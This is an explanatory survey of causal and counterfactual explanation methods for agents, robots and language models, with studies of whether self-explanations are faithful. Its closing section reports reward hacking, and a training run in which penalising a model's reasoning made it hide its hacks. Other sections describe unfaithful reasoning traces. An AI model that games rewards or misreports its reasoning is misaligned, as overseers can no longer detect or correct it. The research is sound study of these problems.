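Amgoud and Cooper show that the methods that search for the nearest input are all credulous. They can always give an answer, but they guarantee only that it works when everything else stays the same. Suppose the morning is wet, the load is 50 kg and the leftover factor is −0.1. The robot would have crossed the bridge with a dry reading, but not if the load had also been 60 kg. With a 30 kg load, it would have crossed whether the reading was wet or dry. "It would have crossed with a dry reading" and "It would have crossed with 30 kg" sound alike, but the first depends on the load, while the second holds for either reading. The robot can prevent the misunderstanding by adding "with the same load" to the explanation about the dry reading.

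Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on earlier findings that people like brief explanations, so we don't yet know whether such reasons also help people predict what a machine will do.

When all inputs are yes-or-no and the classifier is a logical formula, it is quick to check that a proposed change reverses the decision. But checking that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A robot that chooses its route with a large network should therefore say that a 30 kg load would have been enough to change its route, without claiming that this is the smallest load that would.

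## Explaining a course of action by agents and robots

Suppose the robot reaches a charging station on the long road. Its battery is at 60%, enough to reach the clinic, but it stops to charge. The clinic worker, following it on a map, asks why. The robot could answer, "I would have driven on with 80%." That may be true, but it wouldn't tell her that the robot was charging for the journey back. In a course of action, an agent often takes one step because of the consequences of later ones.

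Suppose also that the robot's software awards 10 points for the delivery, subtracts 2 for the delay if the robot charges, and subtracts 20 if the robot runs out of power on the way back. Without a charge, it runs out half the time. Charging is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, and driving on is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. The robot therefore stops to charge, to prevent a breakdown that could happen if it drove on.

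Computer scientists call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A good policy earns a high total reward over time. Many agents learn their policies through model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy after each reward or penalty without building a separate model of the actions' effects. Such an agent may charge at the right times without making an explicit forecast of the journey back that engineers could inspect.

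Other agents make explanation harder still because they react to what the robot does. If the robot had driven on, a second robot might have taken the free charging bay, so the answer to a what-if question has to include what the others would have done. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck. The passenger can't tell from the stop alone whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or dealing with a fault.

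### From an action to its rewards

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain actions by tracing their effects forward to the rewards. Their action influence model is a structural causal model with one change: a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. They applied it to an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. Two of the equations have this form:

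- After "build supply depot": supply depots := f(workers)
- After "train marines": soldiers := g(supply depots, barracks)

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", a program follows the arrows in a causal model from the action to the rewards. More depots allow more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units and buildings, which earns the agent its reward. Long chains could overwhelm a listener, so the program keeps only the first and last links.

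"Why not build barracks?" takes three steps:

1. Record the actual situation, which includes 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers.
2. Use the equations to find the situation in which building barracks would have been the best choice. Here it has 3 supply depots, and the other numbers stay the same.
3. Apply Miller's difference condition and keep only what differs, which is 1 depot against 3.

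The program then fills in a sentence template, producing the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This sentence leaves out both numbers. "It builds barracks once it has three depots" would be far more useful to someone trying to predict the agent, who could easily test it by giving the agent three depots.

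The researchers drew the graph by hand, and the program learned only the equations, using regression on recorded play. They consider the directions of the arrows much easier to specify than the full workings of the environment. That seems fair for a game with published rules, but for the delivery robot, someone would have to know in advance that, for example, cold weather drains the battery.

To check the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action in six test environments. The program calculated how much each equation's variable would change and predicted the action with the largest change. With the best of three regression methods, accuracy ranged from about 57% for a simulated walking robot to 95% for StarCraft II. The robot's actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a joint, and the method can't handle those well. The accuracy depends on the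 rule of choosing the largest change as much as on the equations.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a more basic limitation, which is that the equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy. They therefore show why an action is sensible, which may not be why the agent took it. If the delivery robot's policy were simply to stop at every charging station, an action influence model could still explain a stop in terms of the journey back.

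The explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues split 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed them clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for each correct answer and 1 for each "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
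| --- | --- |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with the agent's smallest actions included | 10.20 |
| Which variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation, and better than those given the list of variables. People given the more detailed version didn't do significantly better than either group. The causal explanations didn't significantly increase trust. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, a rise in trust would have been a bad result.

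The work on distal explanations began with a study of what people mention when they explain the agent's behavior. In 240 explanations from 30 people, references to a future action were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. For example, people said that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

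The resulting system adds two learned parts to the hand-drawn graph. A small decision tree, fitted to the agent's recorded choices, approximates its policy and supplies the reasons for an action. A neural network predicts which later action the current one will make possible. The system can then explain that the agent trains marines because it has fewer soldiers than it needs, and that training them enables an attack. The decision tree predicted the agent's choices better than the action influence model in all six environments, with accuracies between 68% and 97%.

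In a study of 90 people, distal explanations beat no explanation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat ordinary causal explanations only in the task where people had to help the agent build something. Asked "What would you do next?" in that task, people chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations and 50% with causal ones. Knowing what an action prepares for seems most useful to someone who has to fit her own work around it. If the clinic worker knows that the robot is charging for the journey back, she can have the return cargo ready.

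### Effects estimated from recorded games

A causal graph is hard to draw by hand for a game in which dozens of units act at once, so *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates the graph from recorded play. It also stops linking arrows to actions, because when a viewer can see the agent's soldiers destroying a base, an arrow labelled "attack" from soldiers to base adds no information.

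Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. The raw state has 27 numbers for each square, so experts first choose features that people understand, such as how many barracks blue has or how many Heavy units (strong close-range fighters) red has. For each pair of features, the method then works as follows:

1. Fit a sum of many small regression trees that predicts the next change in one feature from the current values of the others.
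2. Ask the fitted model for two predictions, one with the suspected cause at its average and one with it a standard deviation higher. Leave the other features as they were.
3. Repeat this over the recorded situations. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects all lie on the same side of zero.

This gives a global graph of the agent's play as a whole. A local graph covers a single situation and attaches a number to each arrow. In one situation, red was building a Heavy unit and blue was building a barracks. The local graph had an arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units, which can shoot from a distance. Another arrow, with a negative number, ran from blue Ranged units to red Heavy units. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed the Heavy.

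The researchers tested whether local graphs could predict the agent's actions. In MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree and 75.3% for a linear model. CausalXRL was also the most accurate in two other environments, but in the simplest one it was less accurate than the decision tree (91.4% compared with 94.1%). The test included only situations in which the graph contained a cause of the action. The gain may also have little to do with causes, because CausalXRL uses a sum of many trees, which usually predicts better than a single tree. Comparing CausalXRL with the same kind of model without the graph would show whether the graph improves the predictions.

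#### Hidden causes and feedback loops

The estimated effects are causal only if no hidden factor influences both a feature and the later change in another. Zhang and colleagues assume this because, they say, their list includes all the relevant variables. But the features in MicroRTS are counts of units, which omit the units' positions. Suppose red's Heavy units sometimes advance on blue's base, where blue's workers surround and kill them, and the agent builds Ranged units whenever the Heavy units advance. The data would then link more Ranged units to fewer Heavy ones even if the Ranged units never hit anything.

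The researchers accounted for one such factor by adding elapsed game time, because events that tend to happen at the same stage could otherwise look like cause and effect. To test another arrow, they simulated the agent building more Heavy units, and one of these destroyed a red Heavy. This is the right kind of test, but a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the extra units.

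Unlike the structural causal models described so far, these graphs can contain feedback loops. In the example above, more blue Ranged units led to fewer blue Heavy units later (an effect of −0.88), and more Heavy units led to fewer Ranged units (−0.55). Both effects can hold because each arrow runs from a current number to a later change. The researchers interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces, but a limited budget could create the same pattern, since both units cost 2 resources. In the global graph, both arrows disappeared when the researchers required 99% of the estimates to agree instead of 95%, so the loop is among the less certain findings.

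#### Eight experts

Eight experienced strategy game players tried the system. One at first found the loop hard to understand and needed the experimenter's help to see it as a trade-off. The players also answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, and got 8 out of 8 right with the local graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Without it, the experts could look back through earlier states of the game and see scores for how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, but they couldn't look back when they had the graph. The scores may have distracted them, or the earlier states may have misled them, so the graph might account for only part of the difference in results. One sample question also suited the graph unusually well. It asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavy units, which someone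 can answer by looking for an arrow. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

They also describe their graphs, like CAMEL's model of a StarCraft II agent, as surrogates for the agent's behaviour rather than accounts of its internal reasoning. But some arrows may not represent even the agent's behaviour. Whether Ranged units kill Heavy units, for example, depends on the rules of the game and on the opponent, and would be the same if a different agent had built the Ranged units.

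### Rerunning a drive

A fixed graph also suits traffic poorly because the relevant vehicles change from second to second. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which needs no graph, only a simulator that can continue a situation in many plausible ways.

In their first example, a car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car changes lanes and its passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 alternatives, in which the other car may turn, go straight or brake. It then produces two kinds of explanation:

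- For the purpose, it compares the average rewards in the simulations with and without the lane change. Suppose the car reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average with the change and in 26 without it, and never crashes in either case. The purpose is then to save time.
- For the mechanism, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles do. The features with the largest weights become the causes, such as the other car slowing down.

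The second step follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes that correlate most strongly with the outcome across them. In four driving scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the first scenario to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from.

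These simulations are much better evidence than recorded drives, because they include situations that didn't occur. But a correlation across simulations can still suggest the wrong direction of causation. One reason CEMA gave for the lane change was that the other car would be slower than the self-driving car. If the self-driving car had stayed in its lane, it would have had to slow down to about the same speed. The difference in speed is therefore partly a result of the lane change.

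The comparison of rewards has a related weakness. It resembles a medical trial, except that a planner chooses when the simulated car changes lanes, instead of lane changes being assigned at random. If the planner changes lanes mainly when traffic ahead is slow, the simulations with a lane change also differ in traffic from those without one. An engineer could avoid this by running each simulated situation twice, once with the lane change and once without.

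Gyevnar and colleagues asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations and the best explanations written by other people. CEMA's were rated at least as highly, and significantly higher when people didn't know which ones came from CEMA, though by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People who had read the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than people who hadn't, but they had read both kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate CEMA's effect. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. Several participants said they would prefer more cautious driving, which is a sensible reason not to trust the car even if the explanations are good.

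### Causes inside a planning calculation

When an agent chooses its actions by solving a Markov decision process, engineers can treat the calculation itself as a causal model. Nashed and colleagues take this approach. The central equation gives the value of a state s, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the probability that action a leads to the next state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all possible next states. Everything on the right-hand side is a possible cause of the agent's choice, and an engineer can change any of it and repeat the calculation.

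If we ignore γ, this gives four kinds of answer for the robot at the charging station. Suppose that with an 80% charge, the robot would run out of power on the way back only 5% of the time.

| Kind of cause | Actual value | The robot would have driven on if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | battery at 60% | it had been at 80% |
| Probability | 50% chance of running out | it had been below 10% |
| Reward | 20 points lost by running out | it had been fewer than 4 |
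| Future value | driving on is worth 0 points | it had been worth more than 8 |

The clinic worker needs the first answer, and an engineer who suspects that the software is too cautious needs the second or third. Earlier methods typically covered only one of these kinds of answer. Nashed and colleagues find the causes with an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and rank them by a measure of responsibility related to Chockler and Halpern's.

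One test of this approach used a simulated robot that can break down and has to choose among four goals. In one case it turned left, and the most important cause was that it had only two time steps left before a breakdown. In another, the analysis exposed a mistake in the robot's instructions. The designers had set a small reward for repairs instead of a penalty, so the robot's best plan was to visit a repair station again and again. It would therefore never reach one of the goals, so the reward for that goal was no longer a cause of its route.

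These explanations describe how the machine makes decisions only if it actually chooses by this calculation. If a neural network has learned its policy by trial and error, the equation describes a problem the network may have solved well, but not how it reaches its decisions. The exact method is also too slow for large problems, so the researchers offer approximations that look only a limited number of steps ahead or consider fewer combinations of causes.

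In a survey, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and ranked seven explanations for each. For every kind of cause that had a rival method, they preferred the explanation from the causal method. They liked explanations based on the state and on future values best, and those based on rewards and probabilities less. The causal explanations sometimes contained more information. For example, one rival explanation gave only the car's position in the left lane as the reason it moved right, while the causal one also included that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred the causal explanation for those details, regardless of the method used to find them.

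### Reports that affect the agent

The methods so far analyse an agent from outside. Engineers can also train an agent to report its own beliefs, usually by attaching a small network, called a decoder, that translates the agent's memory into a report such as "the insulin is in the blue room". The report may be accurate, but the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on it, so changing "blue" to "red" in the report wouldn't change where the agent goes.

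Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, found that feeding the report back into the agent as an input barely helps. The agent's memory already contains everything in the report, so training gives the agent no reason to use it. They therefore occasionally reset the memory to an earlier state during training but leave the report intact, so that the agent needs the report to recover the lost information.

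The test took place in a virtual building with a central room and four rooms around it. Each outer room contained a duck with a nonsense name such as "dax", and the agent earned a reward for finding the duck it was told to collect. The names usually stayed with the same ducks between rounds but sometimes changed places, so the agent had to keep track of where each name was.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent goes to the room that the report names. It is causally faithful if the agent goes to a different room when someone changes the report. Causal self-talk and ordinary decoders both did well on correlational faithfulness, but causal self-talk did far better on causal faithfulness, where ordinary decoders failed. The strongest version of causal self-talk let the agent act after a memory reset and learn from the rewards.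 Another version trained the agent to copy what it would have done with its memory intact, and had moderate success when the reports were sentences. A third version trained the agent to reconstruct the lost memory, but failed with sentences.

People can also use the reports to steer the agent. When the researchers inserted a correct report at the start of each round, the agent collected more reward than it could by searching. A clinic worker might similarly correct a robot's belief that the bridge is closed.

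This result falls short of explaining an ordinary run. In the experiments, changing a report also required resetting the memory to the start of the episode, so the agent followed the altered report when it had nothing else to rely on. In normal operation it also has its memory, which might override the report. To establish "I would have gone to the red room if I had believed the dax was there", engineers would have to change the belief in both the memory and the report.

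Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a more general version would have to combine an altered report with existing memory. They also trained the reports on the ducks' true locations, which are easy to obtain in a simulator. The reports covered only beliefs about the world. The researchers note that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also include goals and plans.

### Purposes and causes

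People often explain actions by their goals: she went to the fridge in order to get milk. If a robot could do the same, its explanations might need no causes at all. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied how well such explanations suit self-driving cars. They asked 54 people to explain 14 short animations of traffic in several ways:

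- by purpose, or why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal
- by mechanism, or how the scene influenced the car
- by counterfactual, or what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently

Another 382 people then rated the explanations and gave significantly higher ratings to explanations by purpose than to counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found an explanation was how much it seemed to be about the car's goals. Participants referred to mental states as readily when they believed the car was driving itself as when they believed it was an ordinary car.

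Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one by Celar and Byrne, a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals work well for such simple rules, but that people think of a self-driving car as an agent with goals.

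The wording of the tasks may account for part of the difference. For counterfactuals, participants were asked for changes to the scene, and raters may have found a list of changes a poor explanation. The cars were also animations, so nobody could check the purposes attributed to them against any software. The ratings show which explanations people prefer, and these can differ from the ones that help them predict what a machine will do.

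A purpose also involves a counterfactual, but an unusual one, because it changes the action instead of the cause. Suppose a car stops for pedestrians. The standard counterfactual is that if nobody had been crossing, the car would have driven on. The counterfactual for the purpose is that if the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit someone. That would be true even if a brake fault had caused the stop. Avoiding the collision was the car's purpose only if its software predicted the collision and that prediction caused the stop.

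A claim about an action's purpose is also a claim about what caused it, so purposes can't replace causes in an explanation. Suppose a robot stops at a charging station and explains, "I stopped to have enough power for the journey back." This is true only if the expected journey affected its decision to stop. Engineers can test this by cancelling the return trip in the software and running the decision again. If the robot still stops, the explanation is false.

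A learned policy may not contain a forecast that engineers can change, but they can still vary the situation and check whether the behaviour fits the purpose. The Amidar agent seemed to dodge its enemies but failed such a test, apparently because it had memorised its moves. A robot might likewise stop at every charging station because this earned rewards in training. "To get home" would then explain why training produced the habit, but the robot would keep stopping even when it had no journey to make.

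When a purpose does pass such tests, it can be more useful than a list of causes. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that goals stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. If the clinic worker knows the robot's purpose, she can expect it to look for another station when the first is full. But she can't tell from the purpose how low the battery has to be before the robot stops. If the robot said, "I stopped so that I could get back, and with 80% I would have driven on," she would know both.

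## Language models that explain their own answers

Suppose the robot's makers let a language model choose the route. Each morning it reads a short report on the weather, the cargo and the battery, and answers "bridge" or "long road". On the wet morning it answers "long road" and explains that the bridge is risky in the rain. If that is why it chose the long road, changing the weather in the report to dry should change its answer to "bridge", and changing only the battery level should make no difference. An engineer can check both by editing the report and asking again in a new conversation.

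Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on altered inputs like these. Researchers can measure it without knowing how the model reached its answer or judging how convincing the explanation sounds. An older approach, which Mehta used, is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model reports using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests become less informative as the hints stop misleading newer models.

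### The normalised gain

Mayne and colleagues ask an observer to predict a model's answers twice, first without its explanation and then with it. If the two accuracies are A₀ and A₁, the normalised gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the observer's error rate without the explanations. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because there were fewer errors to remove. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the gain is −0.20, and the observer would have done better without the explanations.

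The researchers tested 18 models from five families on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. For each question they picked a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, for example a similar patient who is older. They used real cases because artificial edits can describe patients who make no medical sense. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, for a total of 7,000 counterfactuals. Five other language models acted as the observers, or predictors.

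Every model's explanations helped overall, raising the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations gave no measurable help or made predictions worse. Larger Qwen 3 models explained their answers better than smaller ones, but the researchers found no such trend among closed models.

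Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For two of the models, the researchers calculated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, but the actual gains were about 35%. Randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. The rest comes from explanations that leave out or misstate what mattered, or from predictors that don't make full use of the explanations.

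### Explanations from another model

An explanation might help a predictor just by reminding it how to reason about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Family (three best models) | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
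| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has some access to its own decision-making that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small, since another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The predictors therefore mostly learned how a competent language model would approach the question.

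Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. The share was highest for the smallest Qwen model and about 8% for GPT-5.2. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide for a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Both answers spare the women, which the stated principle can't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

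When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Hiding a social bias was therefore not the usual pattern. Mayne and colleagues think that most failures occur because it is difficult to put into words how the relevant facts affected the decision.

### Unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts

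People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and a patient record with a dozen features seldom surprises anyone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising model behaviour across tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. They ran each prompt 30 times. Another model then flagged odd behaviour and edited the prompt to look for the cause.

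In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function whose "max" and "min" parameters didn't set the limits of its output. Gemma gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of such edits to test explanations. They showed a predictor the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The edits that made little or no difference were hard to spot because the investigating model had selected each of them as a promising one to try.

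Explanations from two Qwen models, one about 50 times the size of the other, didn't help any of five predictors. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not either.

The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The trained models' explanations made weak predictors more accurate but strong ones less accurate. The explanations described specific changes with great confidence and were often wrong. Strong predictors could already answer most of the questions from the conversation alone, so they had more correct answers to lose by relying on the explanations. Testing only on weak predictors would have made the training look successful.

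Karvonen and colleagues got better results with a simpler kind of training, in which the models answered only yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same conversations. But their accuracy doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers trained one small model to predict itself and another to predict the first from the same data, the two did equally well. Mayne and colleagues found evidence for self-knowledge in models without such training, so the results don't directly conflict, but the advantage of self-knowledge may be fragile.

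The written reasoning that some models produce before they answer can also give the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigating model moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, even though the show's popularity had not changed.

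### Human judges and model judges

Most of these predictors were language models, which may not use explanations as people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested both language models and people. They altered general-knowledge questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", in seven ways, for example by replacing a word or adding a fact. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

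Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and a normalised gain of about 5%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may come from thinking about a question for the second time, but it is still a bad result for anyone who wants people's trust to be justified, because accuracy barely improved.

The model judges seemed to benefit far more than the volunteers. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. But the judges could decline to guess, so part of the increase may come from answering more often. The judges also agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of predictions, where chance would give 50%. Gains measured with model judges are therefore poor evidence of how much people would gain.

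The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For instance, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students, and one volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, the volunteers had little basis for a prediction. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

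*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved these predictions.

| Explanation | Extra exact predictions, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
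| Reasoning written step by step before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer, found by altering the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | about 0 |

Much of the benefit of a model's step-by-step reasoning carries over to predicting other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and 18 points on average to predictions of the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of its value came from information about the passage. This may be why step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over later justifications in January, when there was no passage to work through.

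### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain why they found no benefit where Mayne and colleagues did. A patient record has a short list of features, so an explanation can easily cover the few that matter. A long conversation contains hundreds of details that might have affected the answer, so an explanation may omit the one that is changed in the test.

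The strength of the predictors also matters. In Hong and Roth's January study, the weaker judge gained twice as much as the stronger one, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the best available. But predictor strength can't be the whole answer, because explanations from the untrained models in Karvonen and colleagues' study didn't help even the weak predictors.

A third difference is how typical the behaviour was. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a different model's explanation provided most of the gain, which suggests that the explanations mainly gave reasons any competent model would have. Such reasons are much less useful when a model does something other models would not, as in all of Karvonen and colleagues' cases. To test this, one could sort the patient records by how many other models gave the same answer and compare the gains.

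If that account is right, the model's explanations are least likely to help the clinic worker with decisions that surprise her, and she asks about the long road because it surprised her.

### Asking for the smallest change

A person can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and three simple tasks. In one, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The other two involved house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that would really reverse each answer.

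When asked only for a change that would alter their answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. The changes from OpenAI's o3 always worked, but its changes to houses exceeded the smallest that would have worked by an average of 42% of the possible range. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would judge the price to be above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, which anyone could have guessed would work without knowing anything about o3.

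When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models often suggested changes that were too small to do so. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. The changes that worked were close to the smallest possible, but the models found the exact smallest one only about 15% of the time across the three tasks.

Suppose the robot's language model uses the risk score to decide whether to cross. On the wet morning, with the rain reading unchanged, the load would have had to fall from 60 kg to 30 kg for the robot to cross. The explanation "I would have crossed with no cargo" is true but useless to someone waiting for a delivery. "I would have crossed with 55 kg" would be very useful to that person, but it is false because 55 kg is still too heavy.

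Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Rewording the request in 20 ways or measuring the size of a change differently made little difference. To check whether the models' answers were too erratic to have a clear boundary, they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed changes failed with every wording.

This result fits the gains Mayne and colleagues later found. A model can correctly explain that a higher age counted towards heart disease, and so help a predictor, even if it can't tell at what age its answer would have changed. The 2026 study also grouped ages and other numbers into broad bands, so the predictors seldom needed an exact boundary.

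Ordinary software can check a language model's explanation of its own answer. The language model proposes a change to the report, the software reruns the model on the altered report in a new conversation, and the robot mentions the change only if the route changes. The software uses a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier answer may be influenced by it. Since a model can answer differently from one run to the next, the software should also repeat the test several times.

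### Whether the cited reasons had an effect

Engineers can test an explanation without an observer by measuring how much each cited reason affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) measures the causal effect of each concept in a question, which is how much the model's answers change when the researchers change that concept. It compares this effect with how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. The more closely the two match, the more faithful the model is on that question. A faithful model often cites concepts with large effects and rarely cites those with negligible ones.

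Suppose the morning report also mentions who packed the cargo, and the engineers find this:

| Concept | Change in the chance of the long road when it is altered | Share of explanations that cite it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 5 points | 90% |
| Load | 30 points | 40% |
| Who packed the cargo | 45 points | 0% |

The explanations sound sensible, but the model mostly cites the concept that matters least and never mentions the one that matters most. This comparison shows which concept is missing, whereas a normalised gain would show only that the explanations were poor. An engineer could then look for mornings when the packer's name decided the route.

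Mayne and colleagues criticise the method for changing one concept at a time, because concepts can have a combined effect. On the wet morning, for example, the robot would have crossed the bridge only with both a dry reading and a 50 kg load, so each concept appears to have no effect when tested alone. "Because of the rain and the heavy load" would be a true explanation, but a test of single changes would classify it as unfaithful. Engineers can avoid this by also testing pairs of concepts, though the number of tests grows quickly.

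### Training pressure on explanations

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Models sometimes learn to score highly in training through a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that reasons in writing often mentions the shortcut, so its developers can notice it. If they penalise the model for mentioning it, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by keeping it but no longer mentioning it.

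Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

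In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than long training alone, caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

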